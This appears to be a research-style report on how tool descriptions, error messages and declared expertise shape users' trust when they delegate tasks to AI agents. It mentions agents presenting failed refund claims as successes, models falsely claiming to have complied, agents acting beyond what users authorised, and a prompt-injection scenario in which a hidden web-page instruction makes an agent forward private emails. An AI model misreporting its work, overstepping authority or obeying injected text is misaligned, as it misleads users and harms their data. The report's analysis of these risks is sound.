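# Trust calibration in delegation to AI agents: how tool descriptions, error messages and declared expertise shape what users expect

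## What does it mean to trust an AI agent accurately?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, which are programs that act on files, accounts or websites. A person who hands a task to an agent has to predict what it will do. Trust calibration is how closely these predictions match what the agent does.

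More people now have to make these predictions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the AI company Anthropic in which users of its coding agent delegated a task in 27% of interactions in January 2025 and in 39% that August. The theory is much older than AI agents and comes largely from work on autopilots and factory controllers. Many of the later experiments concern AI systems that only give advice.

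A model without tools also leaves the work to the user. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user as the model's hands: the model lists the steps, and a person opens the calendar, creates the ticket and sends the email. That person can stop at any step. Once the model has tools, it can carry out the steps without a person.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a user types "sort out my refund" into an application that runs an agent. One common way to connect the model to tools is the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The protocol calls the application a client, which talks to programs called servers that offer tools. The table below follows the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the current specification that covers tool use, but the refund example is invented.

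| Step | Text the model reads | Text the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user's sentence, plus the name, description and input format of each available tool | The sentence; perhaps a list of tools with display titles and icons |
| Plan | Everything so far, and the plan as the model writes it | The whole plan, a summary or nothing |
| Tool call | The call it has just written: the claim tool, an order number, a reason | Perhaps a prompt that shows these inputs and asks for confirmation |
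| Tool result | "Claim rejected: return window closed", with a flag that marks an error | Perhaps a status line; the full text only if the application displays it |
| Final report | All of the above | The model's closing message |

The middle steps can repeat many times before the final report. "Perhaps" appears often in the right-hand column because the protocol does not require a particular interface. It recommends, but does not require, that applications show which tools the model can use, signal each tool call, and ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. Two applications built on the same standard may therefore show users very different amounts of detail about how the same refund is processed.

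A *tool description* states what a tool does, what inputs it takes and what it returns. The specification classes it as human-readable, but it is written mainly for the model. For example, guidance in the same document says a developer whose tool creates shopping baskets that expire should put the expiry time in the description "so the model can see it". The Model Context Protocol software documentation reserves a separate field, the title, for interfaces and end users. The user may therefore decide what to expect from the title "Refund Assistant", while the model selects the tool based on a description the user never reads.

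Under the specification, applications should also pass a tool's execution errors to the model so that it can correct its call and retry. The error-handling rules contain no recommendation to pass these errors to the user. When the shop rejects the claim, the model may try another approach, and the user may learn of the rejection only if the final message mentions it. A failure that the agent does not report, or reports as a success, is a *silent failure*.

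### Trust, reliance, delegation and adoption

The standard account of trust in machines is Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as, roughly, the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and that person has something to lose. They define reliance as a behaviour. They borrow a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape behaviour, though other factors can interfere at each link. For example, an operator may trust a machine and still not use it because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves.

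For AI agents, it is more useful to define *trust* slightly more narrowly, as the user's expectation that the agent will do what they want. In Lee and See's chain, this is closer to belief than to attitude. We can compare an expectation with a success rate, which is hard to do with a feeling. *Reliance* is what the user does, whether that is delegating, adopting, checking or refusing. *Overreliance* means relying on the agent where it fails, and *underreliance* means refusing it where it would succeed.

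*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites some research in which trust drives delegation and other research in which reported trust and actual reliance diverge. So if people report more trust on a questionnaire after reading a confident introduction, that doesn't show that they would delegate more tasks, still less that they would delegate the right ones.

*Delegation* means letting the agent act before the user has seen the result. *Adoption* means accepting or rejecting an output after seeing it. A user who reads a refund letter drafted by a chatbot and then sends it has adopted the draft, while a user who lets an agent file the refund claim has delegated the task.

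The literature does not use these words consistently. Mittal and colleagues define delegation as a transfer of authority to execute a task, which matches the meaning used here. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework paper from Google DeepMind, also includes responsibility, accountability and clear boundaries in the transfer. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) uses "delegation" for the choice between accepting an AI's output and acting independently, with an inline code suggestion as one example. This report calls that adoption. The paper's experiment is careful, but its participants never let a system act on an account, so its findings should be applied to delegation with caution, as should those of many other papers with "delegation" in the title.

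### Why delegation is harder to judge

People can check a draft letter for errors such as a wrong order number, but when they decide whether to let an agent file a claim, there is no claim to check yet. They have to predict how well the agent will do from the available signals. One general signal is *declared expertise*, a claim about the system's overall competence made through a label, a persona, an introduction or an accuracy figure. *Stated confidence* is narrower, and refers to how sure the agent says it is of a particular answer or action.

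The forecast also covers choices the user has not made. Mittal and colleagues argue that users cannot avoid handing over discretion, because they delegate in short, underspecified instructions. "Sort out my refund" does not specify which purchase, whether store credit is acceptable, or how hard to press the seller. The agent has to interpret the request, choose the actions and decide how to describe them afterwards.

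How much damage a poor forecast can do depends on two properties of the task, which Tomašev and colleagues call verifiability (how easily someone can check the outcome) and reversibility (how far someone can undo the effects). If a result is easy to check and undo, a poor forecast does little damage, since the user can inspect the outcome and start again. Drafting an email is reversible in their scheme, but sending one to an outsider is not, so the user can't start again once the agent has sent it.

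People do seem to treat irreversible acts differently. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates carry out five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and can change files and send messages. After each task, the students rated on five-point scales how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted to approve its actions first. For writing and sending an email to a professor, trust averaged 3.10 and the wish to approve averaged 4.65. For the other four tasks, average trust ranged from 3.80 to 3.95 and the wish to approve from 2.40 to 2.85. The researchers had classed one of those four, checking that the right version of an assignment was ready to submit, as the highest-stakes task, but the students could look at the file themselves before anything happened to it.

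This is one of the few studies in which the agent really acts, but it is small. The email came from a test account, and as Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge, the two tasks differ in several ways besides reversibility. The students also rated the email task as the least successful (3.70, against 4.30 or more for the others), so weaker emails may explain some of the lower trust. The gap in the wish to approve is probably too large for weaker emails to explain all of it.

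In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about written scenarios drawn from 45 uses of an agent. In their open answers, many respondents were content to let the agent do much of the work as long as a person kept some oversight or the final decision. These are stated preferences about imagined agents. Wheeler and colleagues also note that most research on trust in AI studied people who still made the decision themselves, and that delegating a whole task is a different act from taking advice. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) describes using an agent that can reach external systems as already a form of delegation, so there may be no separate moment of decision.

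### Calibration and discrimination

Lee and See's review starts with examples of too much and too little trust in automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. This is overtrust, where trust exceeds what the machine can do, and it leads to misuse. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Their trust fell short of what the machine could do, which is distrust and leads to disuse. Misuse and disuse correspond closely to overreliance and underreliance.

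Their account of appropriate trust has three parts:

- Calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust and the machine's capabilities.
- Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. It is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.
- Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function (functional specificity) or a particular moment (temporal specificity), as opposed to the whole system over the long run.

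For agents, *calibration* can be defined more strictly as agreement between how often the user expects the agent to succeed and how often it does. *Discrimination* is the user's ability to tell tasks the agent will succeed on from tasks it will fail on. It covers most of what Lee and See split between resolution and specificity, because a user who cannot distinguish one of the agent's functions from another, or its performance today from its performance last month, cannot predict which tasks it will succeed on either.

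A user can easily have good calibration but poor discrimination. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of calendar edits and 60% of refund claims, and a user, Ana, gives it 100 of each. It succeeds on 155 of the 200 tasks, or 77.5%. Ana expects a 77.5% chance of success on every task. Her expectation matches the overall success rate, so she is calibrated on average by the definition above. But she is 17.5 points too pessimistic about calendar edits and 17.5 points too optimistic about refund claims, and her expectation gives her no reason to delegate one kind of task and keep the other.

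Ben expects the agent to succeed on 95% of calendar edits and 60% of refunds. Both estimates are correct, so he is well calibrated and knows which task is safer to delegate. Carla expects 80% and 45%. Each of her estimates is 15 points too low, so she is poorly calibrated, but she still knows which task is safer to delegate.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, shows how much this matters. It squares the gap between each expectation and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) and averages the results over all tasks. Lower scores are better. Ben scores 0.144, Carla 0.166 and Ana 0.174. Carla forecasts better than Ana, even though Carla is wrong about both tasks and Ana is right on average. The ranking depends on the numbers used. If Carla's expectations were 20 points too low on each task, she would do worse than Ana. The ranking also doesn't account for how much harm each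 kind of mistake does, which matters when deciding whether to delegate.

Even Ben can only tell which types of task are more likely to fail. He knows that about 40 in 100 refund claims will fail, but not which ones. To do better, he would need information about the individual claim, for instance that this shop changed its returns form last week. A general accuracy figure cannot supply that. If correct, it turns an overconfident user into one like Ana. The agent's stated confidence could in principle help Ben if it is higher for claims that succeed than for those that fail.

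The literature often uses "calibrated" more loosely. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that their students calibrated trust per task. The students' trust ratings did vary by task, which discrimination requires, but the researchers did not compare the ratings with how often OpenClaw succeeds at each kind of task over repeated attempts. It is therefore unknown whether the differences in trust matched differences in OpenClaw's reliability.

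### Can it, will it do it well, and will it stay within what was meant?

A user who delegates the refund makes at least three predictions about the agent's success. The first is whether the agent can file a claim at all, which depends on its tools and its access to the account. The second is whether it will file the claim well, with the right order, the full amount and a reason the shop accepts. The third is whether it will keep to what the user had in mind. An agent might recover the money by closing the user's account with the shop, which nobody asked it to do. The *authorisation boundary* is the limit of what the user meant to permit, as opposed to what the agent is technically able to do.

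Lee and See name three bases of trust in a machine: performance (what it does, including its ability and reliability), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers built it). These only loosely match the three predictions. Performance covers both ability and quality, while staying within bounds involves both process and purpose. The closest match for staying within bounds may be integrity, which Lee and See link to process and which means adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable.

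They also observe that people infer one basis from another, for example how a machine works from how well it performs. A user who has watched an agent make ten correct calendar edits could easily conclude that it also knows when to stop and ask. This kind of inference was less risky with older automation, such as an autopilot, because those systems worked within a fixed set of actions, as Mittal and colleagues point out.

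An agent can do a task well but overstep its bounds. In the email task, most of the students in Pochampally and colleagues' study judged the content adequate or good, but all 20 named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part. The researchers call this "delegation regret", in which the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without asking. Mittal and colleagues built their catalogue of 23 kinds of delegation failure around the same distinction, leaving out cases where the agent lacked the ability. They argue that an agent can pass its developer's tests and still fail the person who delegated the work.

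This third prediction is also the hardest to score. Developers can estimate how often an agent files a valid claim by running it many times. But only the user can judge whether the agent stayed within what they meant, and they may not have decided exactly what they meant in advance. One student in the email study had told the agent to send the message once it was written, but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review it.

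## How do people form and revise expectations of an AI system?

A user who hands a refund claim to an AI agent already has expectations of it. Tool descriptions, error messages and claims of expertise shape those expectations, so their effect depends on how people form expectations and how readily they revise them. People start with a belief about the agent, revise it as they use the agent, and generalise from tasks they have seen to tasks they haven't.

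In the experiments below, AI systems answered questions or gave advice, and in one case the researchers had written the answers in advance. None of the systems acted on someone's behalf, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents.

### Learning from ten trials

Biswas and colleagues studied most of this process in an experiment with 240 American adults. Participants worked with what appeared to be a single AI assistant on three tasks: judging whether a sentence was grammatical, planning a one-day trip, and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. Each participant did ten trials of each task, with the tasks in random order. After every trial, they saw the correct answer and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

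On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer for them. They saw the AI's answer only after choosing, so this was closer to delegation than to adoption, despite the paper's wording. Still, the worst outcome was a wrong answer and a smaller bonus.

People's starting beliefs differed before they had seen any evidence. Each extra point on a five-point measure of general willingness to trust automation went with a starting belief about 8 points higher. People with higher AI literacy scores also started out slightly more optimistic. The way someone introduces a system can change starting beliefs too.

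The usual standard for judging whether people learn at the right speed is Bayes' rule, which specifies how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. A belief about a success rate is conveniently written as a Beta distribution, whose two parameters work like counts of successes and failures already seen. A user who starts with Beta(8, 2) expects the agent to succeed 80% of the time, and holds that belief about as firmly as someone who has seen it succeed at eight of ten tasks.

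Suppose the agent now handles ten refund claims and five succeed. Bayes' rule adds the new counts to the old ones, which gives Beta(13, 7) and lowers the mean from 0.8 to 13/20, or 0.65. A user who moves only half as far ends at 0.725. If delegating is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 70%, this user will keep delegating when a user who followed Bayes' rule would stop.

The same arithmetic works one outcome at a time. After outcome number *t*, the mean should move by

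(outcome − current mean) / (*n* + *t*),

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and *n* is the sum of the two starting parameters (here 10). If the first claim fails, the mean falls by 0.8/11, from 0.80 to about 0.73. If it succeeds, the mean rises by only 0.2/11, to about 0.82. So a user with high expectations should react four times as strongly to a first failure as to a first success. A sharp drop after one error is not irrational in itself, although studies of "algorithm aversion" have found drops larger than Bayes' rule would justify.

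To find *n* for each participant, Biswas and colleagues asked before each task what the participant would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. Answers that are far apart indicate a loosely held belief and a small *n*. The researchers then compared how far people's beliefs moved with how far they would have moved under Bayes' rule. On average, beliefs moved 0.52 times as far, or about half as much as people's own answers implied. That estimate uses only 3,430 belief changes because the researchers applied strict consistency checks to the hypothetical answers, but looser rules that kept more of the data gave 0.47 to 0.49.

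Ten trials are too few to show whether people who update slowly eventually reach an accurate estimate. Suppose a user with the Beta(8, 2) belief, which has a mean of 0.8, always moved only half as far from that starting estimate as Bayes' rule implies. After hundreds of claims with an agent that succeeds half the time, their estimate would settle at about 0.65 instead of 0.5.

### What carries over to the next task

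Participants carried over some of their belief from one task to the next. In the main statistical model, a belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3 points higher in the next. In a simpler model, the difference was about 4 points.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. If the same model does both tasks, a good record on one is at least weak evidence about the other. Carry-over becomes a mistake when people assume that the system's abilities are more closely linked than they are. An earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), provides some evidence that people do assume this. It found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

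The headline figure for the carry-over is also uncertain. Some people rate AI highly on everything, which alone would produce a correlation between their beliefs about successive tasks. When each participant is compared only with themselves, the carry-over shrinks to 0.4 points per 10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, this check probably understates the effect, because it uses only two transitions per person. An unusually high starting belief in the second task tends to raise the belief at the end of that task, and it also makes the starting belief in the third task look low by comparison. Together, these effects lower the estimate.

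Task order gives a better test, since the researchers randomised it. Participants' initial expectations for a new task were about 5 points higher if the AI had been right 90% of the time on the previous task than if it had been right 30% of the time. Experience on one task therefore seems to affect expectations of the next, but only slightly, given the 60-point difference in actual accuracy.

Beliefs also predicted whether people handed the question to the AI. A belief 30 points higher went with about 1.8 times the odds of doing so, with self-confidence held constant. Self-confidence 30 points higher went with odds over a third lower when belief was held constant. These are correlations, since the experiment did not set anyone's beliefs directly.

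Participants also handed over more of the trip and picture questions than the grammar questions, which fits the AI's lower accuracy on grammar. They may have recognized this difference to some extent, or they may have felt more able to judge grammar themselves. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the AI always did worst on grammar.

### Generalising from a few examples

Real users meet far more than three kinds of task and can try only a few before deciding what to hand over, so they have to judge the rest from those few. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for how a person who has seen a model answer one question forms a belief about whether it will answer a different one correctly.

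In one survey, respondents first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw a model's response to another question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two widely used test collections and covered subjects from law to logic puzzles.

Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that probably would. They used more of those in later rounds and collected 18,972 examples in total. Given one new pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT would rank them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline that used only whether the first question had been answered correctly. So people's generalisations follow patterns that a program can learn. According to BERT's predictions, people are more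 likely to revise a belief after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

These generalisations matter because they decide what people use a model for. A conventional test fixes the questions in advance and counts correct answers. Vafa and colleagues instead define performance in use as

Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)),

where *h* is the share of a person's questions to model *f* that are question *x*, and *t* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A better model gets more questions right, which raises *t*. But people may also give it different questions, which changes *h*, and this can lower the total.

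Their illustration compares two models that can both do all arithmetic. The weaker model can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 questions of each kind. A user correctly works out that the weaker model is good only for arithmetic, gives it those 100 questions and gets 100 right answers. The same user sees the stronger model do multivariable calculus, assumes it can also do single-variable calculus, and gives it all 300 questions. It gets 200 right, or 67%. The stronger model is less accurate in use, even though it does at least as well on every question.

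The user of the stronger model gets 100 more right answers, along with 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, this user would have been better off with the weaker model. An agent's wrong answer can be a claim filed against the wrong order, which takes more effort to correct than a wrong sum.

Vafa and colleagues then looked for this effect in eight real models. Their score rewards high belief in right answers and low belief in wrong ones, with an adjustable weight on wrong answers. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight (0.569) for a user who deploys a model whenever success seems more likely than not. For a user who requires 99% confidence, it had the worst (0.379), and the much smaller Alpaca had the best (0.392).

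This result is weaker than the argument it is meant to support. BERT supplied the beliefs in this part of the study, so no real users chose where to deploy anything. The gap between first and last place in the strictest setting is only 0.013, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and GPT-4 was still ahead at a 90% threshold. All eight models are also several generations old. The logic of the calculus example doesn't depend on the model, but it is unknown whether current models produce the same reversal.

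Llama-2 70B correctly tracked players swapping positions in a football puzzle, and respondents who saw this raised their estimate that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, but it failed. Their inference would have been safe if the solver had been a person. *This human study did not involve human subjects*, a 2026 paper on using language models as stand-ins for people in research, describes the general pattern.

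*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises work by Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), who found that people project human ideas of difficulty onto language models even though these don't apply. The paper gives the example of a model that can define "metaphor" correctly but does poorly at picking out texts that contain one, a task that anyone who understood the definition would find easy.

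A model's explanations can make users more confident that they can predict its behavior, with little gain in accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants tried to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. When they could read the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

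### What happens without feedback

Participants in the scripted experiment saw the correct answer after every trial, but users of AI systems often don't. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this matters. Their participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

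The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation, depending on the adviser's record in the first four. "Feedback" means participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participants unsure of their own answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
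| 2: participants unsure of their own answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participants sure of their own answer | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3: participants sure of their own answer | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

Experiment 3 gives the cleanest comparison because it randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. With feedback, the adviser's record made a large difference. Without feedback, people showed no sign of having learned which kind of adviser they had. The adviser that had always been wrong did slightly better than the one that had always been right, but the difference was not statistically significant.

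In the fifth conversation of Experiment 3, the adviser was always wrong, and the participants had started out right and on average 95% confident. The 67% of those with a previously reliable adviser who changed their answer therefore gave up a correct one. Feedback had shown them how good the adviser was in general but, like a general accuracy figure, it did not help them recognise the one answer they should have rejected.

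Jones and colleagues found that trust in an adviser mostly started high and fell when feedback revealed errors, though they had expected people to start out wary and gain trust as the adviser proved itself. In Experiment 4, which compared language models with human advisers, participants who disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was a language model and 50% of the time if it was a person. Participants weren't told which they were talking to, but nearly everyone with an AI adviser guessed correctly afterwards. The pattern was more mixed in the ChatGPT interviews in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), where some users expected high accuracy and grew cautious after seeing errors, while others expected little and were impressed as it improved.

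People could partly recognize bad advice even without feedback. In Experiment 2, participants who got no feedback rated the always-wrong adviser as making more errors than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally often. In Experiment 1, participants who got feedback rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still switched to its answer.

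This seems to conflict with the finding that beliefs about accuracy predict delegation. One likely reason is that participants in the scripted experiment chose before they saw the AI's answer, so they had little besides their expectations to go on. Jones and colleagues' participants had just heard an argument for a specific answer, which could persuade them whatever they thought of its source. In Experiment 3, a one-line hint with no argument changed 17% of answers, compared with 42% for a conversation. Someone deciding whether to delegate a refund claim has not yet seen a result that could persuade them, so a mistaken expectation may do more damage in delegation than in advice.

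People were best at resisting false claims on subjects where they were confident. Across all four experiments, language models arguing with participants who were 90% confident succeeded about 17 percentage points more often when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. With participants who were 50% confident, the difference was about 1 point. In the ChatGPT interviews, most users likewise said they could spot errors on familiar subjects, while one described relying on whether the phrasing seemed "weird". This is a problem for delegation, since people often hand over tasks because they lack the knowledge to do them.

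These experiments have limits. The advisers had instructions to persuade, including with false information, whereas an agent that mishandles a refund is usually not trying to mislead anyone. Participants were mostly students and earned nothing extra for being right. They also had only five short conversations with the adviser, and people might learn more from months of ordinary use.

### When nobody checks the agent's work

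Feedback on an agent's work is often slow or missing. A refund may take weeks to arrive, and a user who delegated the claim to save time has little reason to keep checking. In the meantime, the user's main evidence of how well the agent did is its closing message.

A system's reply to a request it cannot fulfill may not reveal much about its limits. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined logs of conversations in which users asked chat models for things the models could not do. The models sometimes refused, qualified their answer or steered the user to a different task. At other times they falsely claimed to have complied, or attempted the task without mentioning any limitation. Unlike a refusal, a false claim of success hides the system's limits from the user.

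The earlier refund example shows how this affects a user's expectations. The user starts at Beta(8, 2), and the agent again succeeds on five claims out of ten, but this time it presents three of the five failures as successes. The user therefore counts eight successes and two failures and updates to Beta(16, 4). The expected success rate stays at 0.80, even though the user has followed Bayes' rule exactly. The slow learner with accurate feedback, who stopped at 0.725, is closer to the agent's actual rate of 0.50. If the agent presents all five failures as successes, the user's expectation rises to 0.90.

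Checking outcomes would fix this. Reasoning more carefully about the agent's reports would not, unless the user also allowed for the chance that some are false. Checking the bank account for a few randomly chosen claims gives less evidence than checking it for all of them, but the evidence isn't skewed. Checking only the claims that look suspicious would tend to miss silent failures.

Too little trust can also go uncorrected. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, participants saw what the AI would have answered even when they had chosen to answer themselves. But outside the laboratory, someone who files their own refund claim doesn't find out whether the agent would have got the money back. A user who gives up on an agent after one early failure therefore stops seeing evidence that might change their mind, even if the agent would succeed on most of their other tasks.

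## Do tool descriptions tell users what an agent will do?

A tool description covers only what the tool makes possible. The model chooses whether to use the tool for a particular request, and the application determines whether the user gets a chance to stop the action. Even so, the description looks like good evidence of what the agent will do, and people can read it without ever having used the agent. Most of the evidence on how people interpret such information comes from studies of chatbots, phone apps and assistants that only give advice, and only one small study involved an agent that took actions.

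### What a tool description contains

This invented description of a refund tool follows the Model Context Protocol format:

```json
{
  "name": "submit_refund_claim",
  "title": "Refund Assistant",
  "description": "Submits a refund claim for a past order.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string", "description": "Order number" },
      "reason": { "type": "string", "description": "Reason for the claim" }
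    },
    "required": ["order_id", "reason"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": false,
    "idempotentHint": false,
    "openWorldHint": true
  }
}
```

The input schema lists the information the model must supply, here an order number and a reason. The annotations are hints about how the tool behaves. A user who read the whole tool definition would learn that the tool can file a claim, but not whether the shop pays in cash or store credit, whether they can withdraw the claim later, or which claims the shop tends to reject.

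Annotations are optional in the July 2026 version of the specification, which Granados described as the latest that September. The specification's tools page does not define the individual hints. The meanings and defaults in this table come from a March blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026).

| Hint | Question it answers | Default | What an application might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | If yes, skip the confirmation prompt |
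| `destructiveHint` | If the tool changes something, is the change destructive, as opposed to additive? | Yes | If yes, show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same inputs? | No | If yes, retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool interact with outside entities? | Yes | If yes, check the results for untrusted content |

The refund tool only adds a claim to the shop's records, but repeating the call isn't safe because it might file a second claim.

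If a developer provides no hints, the application should assume by default that the tool can make destructive changes and reach outside systems. But many servers come without hints, and applications vary in how strictly they apply these cautious defaults.

### Can applications trust the hints?

Tool descriptions can tell users what an agent will do if users trust the server that supplies them. A server could mark a tool as read-only and then use it to delete the user's files. The Model Context Protocol specification requires applications to treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the documentation for one of the protocol's software kits, extends this warning even to the tool's title.

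During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, who helped create the Model Context Protocol, asked how an application could use a flag that it couldn't trust. The project settled on calling every such flag a hint and letting each application decide how much weight to give it. According to the protocol's maintainers, most applications treat installing a server as the sign of trust. So a user who installs a server is also taken to trust its hints, probably without having seen them. If the application skips confirmation for tools marked read-only, a false hint removes the prompt that might have alerted the user.

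Hints can mislead users even when developers set them honestly. Sending an email adds a message and overwrites nothing, so a developer could reasonably mark an email tool as non-destructive. But the sender can't take the email back, and students using the OpenClaw agent wanted to approve sending emails in advance more than any other task. None of the four hints covers whether the user can undo an action.

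The hints also describe each tool separately, although the risk can depend on which tools are combined. The maintainers cite what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. If an agent can read a user's email, open web pages and send messages, an attacker could hide instructions in a web page that lead the model to forward private emails. The user could read accurate descriptions of all three tools without noticing this risk.

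A Model Context Protocol interest group is assessing whether the four hints are adequate and considering six proposals for changes. The maintainers advise developers to use hints to improve the interface, but to rely on firmer controls, such as restricting network access, when they need a guarantee.

### How the text reaches a user

Users usually first see tools in a list of connectors, the add-ons that link an agent to outside services. The list may show little more than a title and an icon, and it can go out of date. Under the specification, a server can change its tools and should notify applications that requested updates. Each application then determines how to inform the user.

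When a tool needs access to an account, such as email, the user sees a consent screen. The account provider, rather than the tool's developer, often writes this screen, and it usually describes permissions, such as reading and sending email. The user therefore learns what access they are granting, but not what the agent will do with it.

An approval dialog appears later, just before a tool call. The specification recommends showing the user the inputs, which for the refund tool are the order number and the reason. According to the maintainers, no application displayed the hints in these dialogs as of March 2026, even though a hint can determine whether the dialog appears. The tool's name may also be ambiguous, because two servers can each offer a tool called "search". Unless the application adds a label, a user who approves "search" cannot tell which one will run.

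Finally, the user can ask the agent what it can do. The answer may draw on the full descriptions, but agents sometimes describe their tools incorrectly.

A tool description can give the model important information that doesn't reach the user. Suppose a refund tool's description includes the sentence "Orders over 30 days old receive store credit only." The user sees "Refund Assistant" in the connector list, a request for access to past orders on the consent screen, and an order number with "arrived damaged" in the approval dialog. Unless the agent mentions the restriction, a user who wants cash for an older order could approve every step and learn about the store credit only when it arrives.

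### How good are the descriptions themselves?

Showing users the full description would help only if the description were accurate and complete. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,831 public Model Context Protocol servers collected by March 2025. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, compare the tool descriptions with the matching code and identify problems. The table shows six of the 18 kinds of problem they found and what each might prevent a reader from predicting.

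| Problem | Cases | What a reader might fail to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tool names | 7,894 | Which of several tools will act |
| Wrong parameter meanings | 3,449 | What information the tool will use |
| No description of return values | 3,093 | What the agent will learn from the call |
| Undeclared behaviour | 931 | What else the tool does |
| Missing side effects | 773 | What else changes as a result |
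| Described behaviour absent from the code | 572 | Whether the tool can do the job at all |

Repeated tool names are the most common problem but probably the least worrying for users. A name such as "read_file" can be accurate, and it causes trouble mainly when an agent has several servers that use it. Undeclared behaviour and side effects missing from the description are rarer but matter more for delegation, because even a careful reader could not foresee the consequences.

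These counts are approximate because a language model identified the problems and could have missed real ones or reported false ones. The researchers also did not run the tools. The servers date from the protocol's first months, so today's descriptions may be better or worse.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether descriptions affect which tool a model picks. They took ten groups of five real servers, with equivalent functions within each group, and fixed the problems in only one server's description per group. GPT-4o mini chose the server with the improved description for 72% of 1,000 requests, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

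The advantage was largest for the vaguest requests, at 78%, and smallest for the most detailed, at 68%. Descriptions may therefore affect the choice of tool more when a user types "sort out my refund" than when the user specifies an order and a seller. The competing servers did equivalent jobs, so the experiment shows only that the model chose servers with improved descriptions more often. A well-written description might also make the model more likely to choose a poor tool.

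Wang and colleagues measured the quality of tool descriptions and their effects on a model. They did not test users' predictions, so their study cannot show how often bad descriptions lead people to misunderstand an agent, or whether better ones would help.

### What users believe a system can do

The studies below show how people form ideas about a system's capabilities, and how much they notice when an interface lists those capabilities. None of them tested how well people can predict an agent's actions from real tool descriptions.

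*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* used logs from a free chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The chatbot had no web access, could not run code or accept files, and remembered nothing from earlier conversations. The researchers looked for prompts in which users assumed it had abilities like these, for example by giving it a web address and asking it to use data from the page. A language model flagged 754 candidates from 11,429 conversations about Python programming, and the researchers checked them by hand. They found at least one such prompt in 450 conversations.

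That is about 4% of the conversations, but the share of users who misunderstood the chatbot could be higher or lower. Some may have been testing it with requests they expected to fail. Others may have wrongly believed that it could search the web but never asked it to, so the logs would not show their mistake. The researchers also counted only eight kinds of misconception that were easy to recognise from text. In an earlier attempt with more categories, they often disagreed about what users believed. For instance, they could not tell whether someone who asked if a program "works" expected the chatbot to run it.

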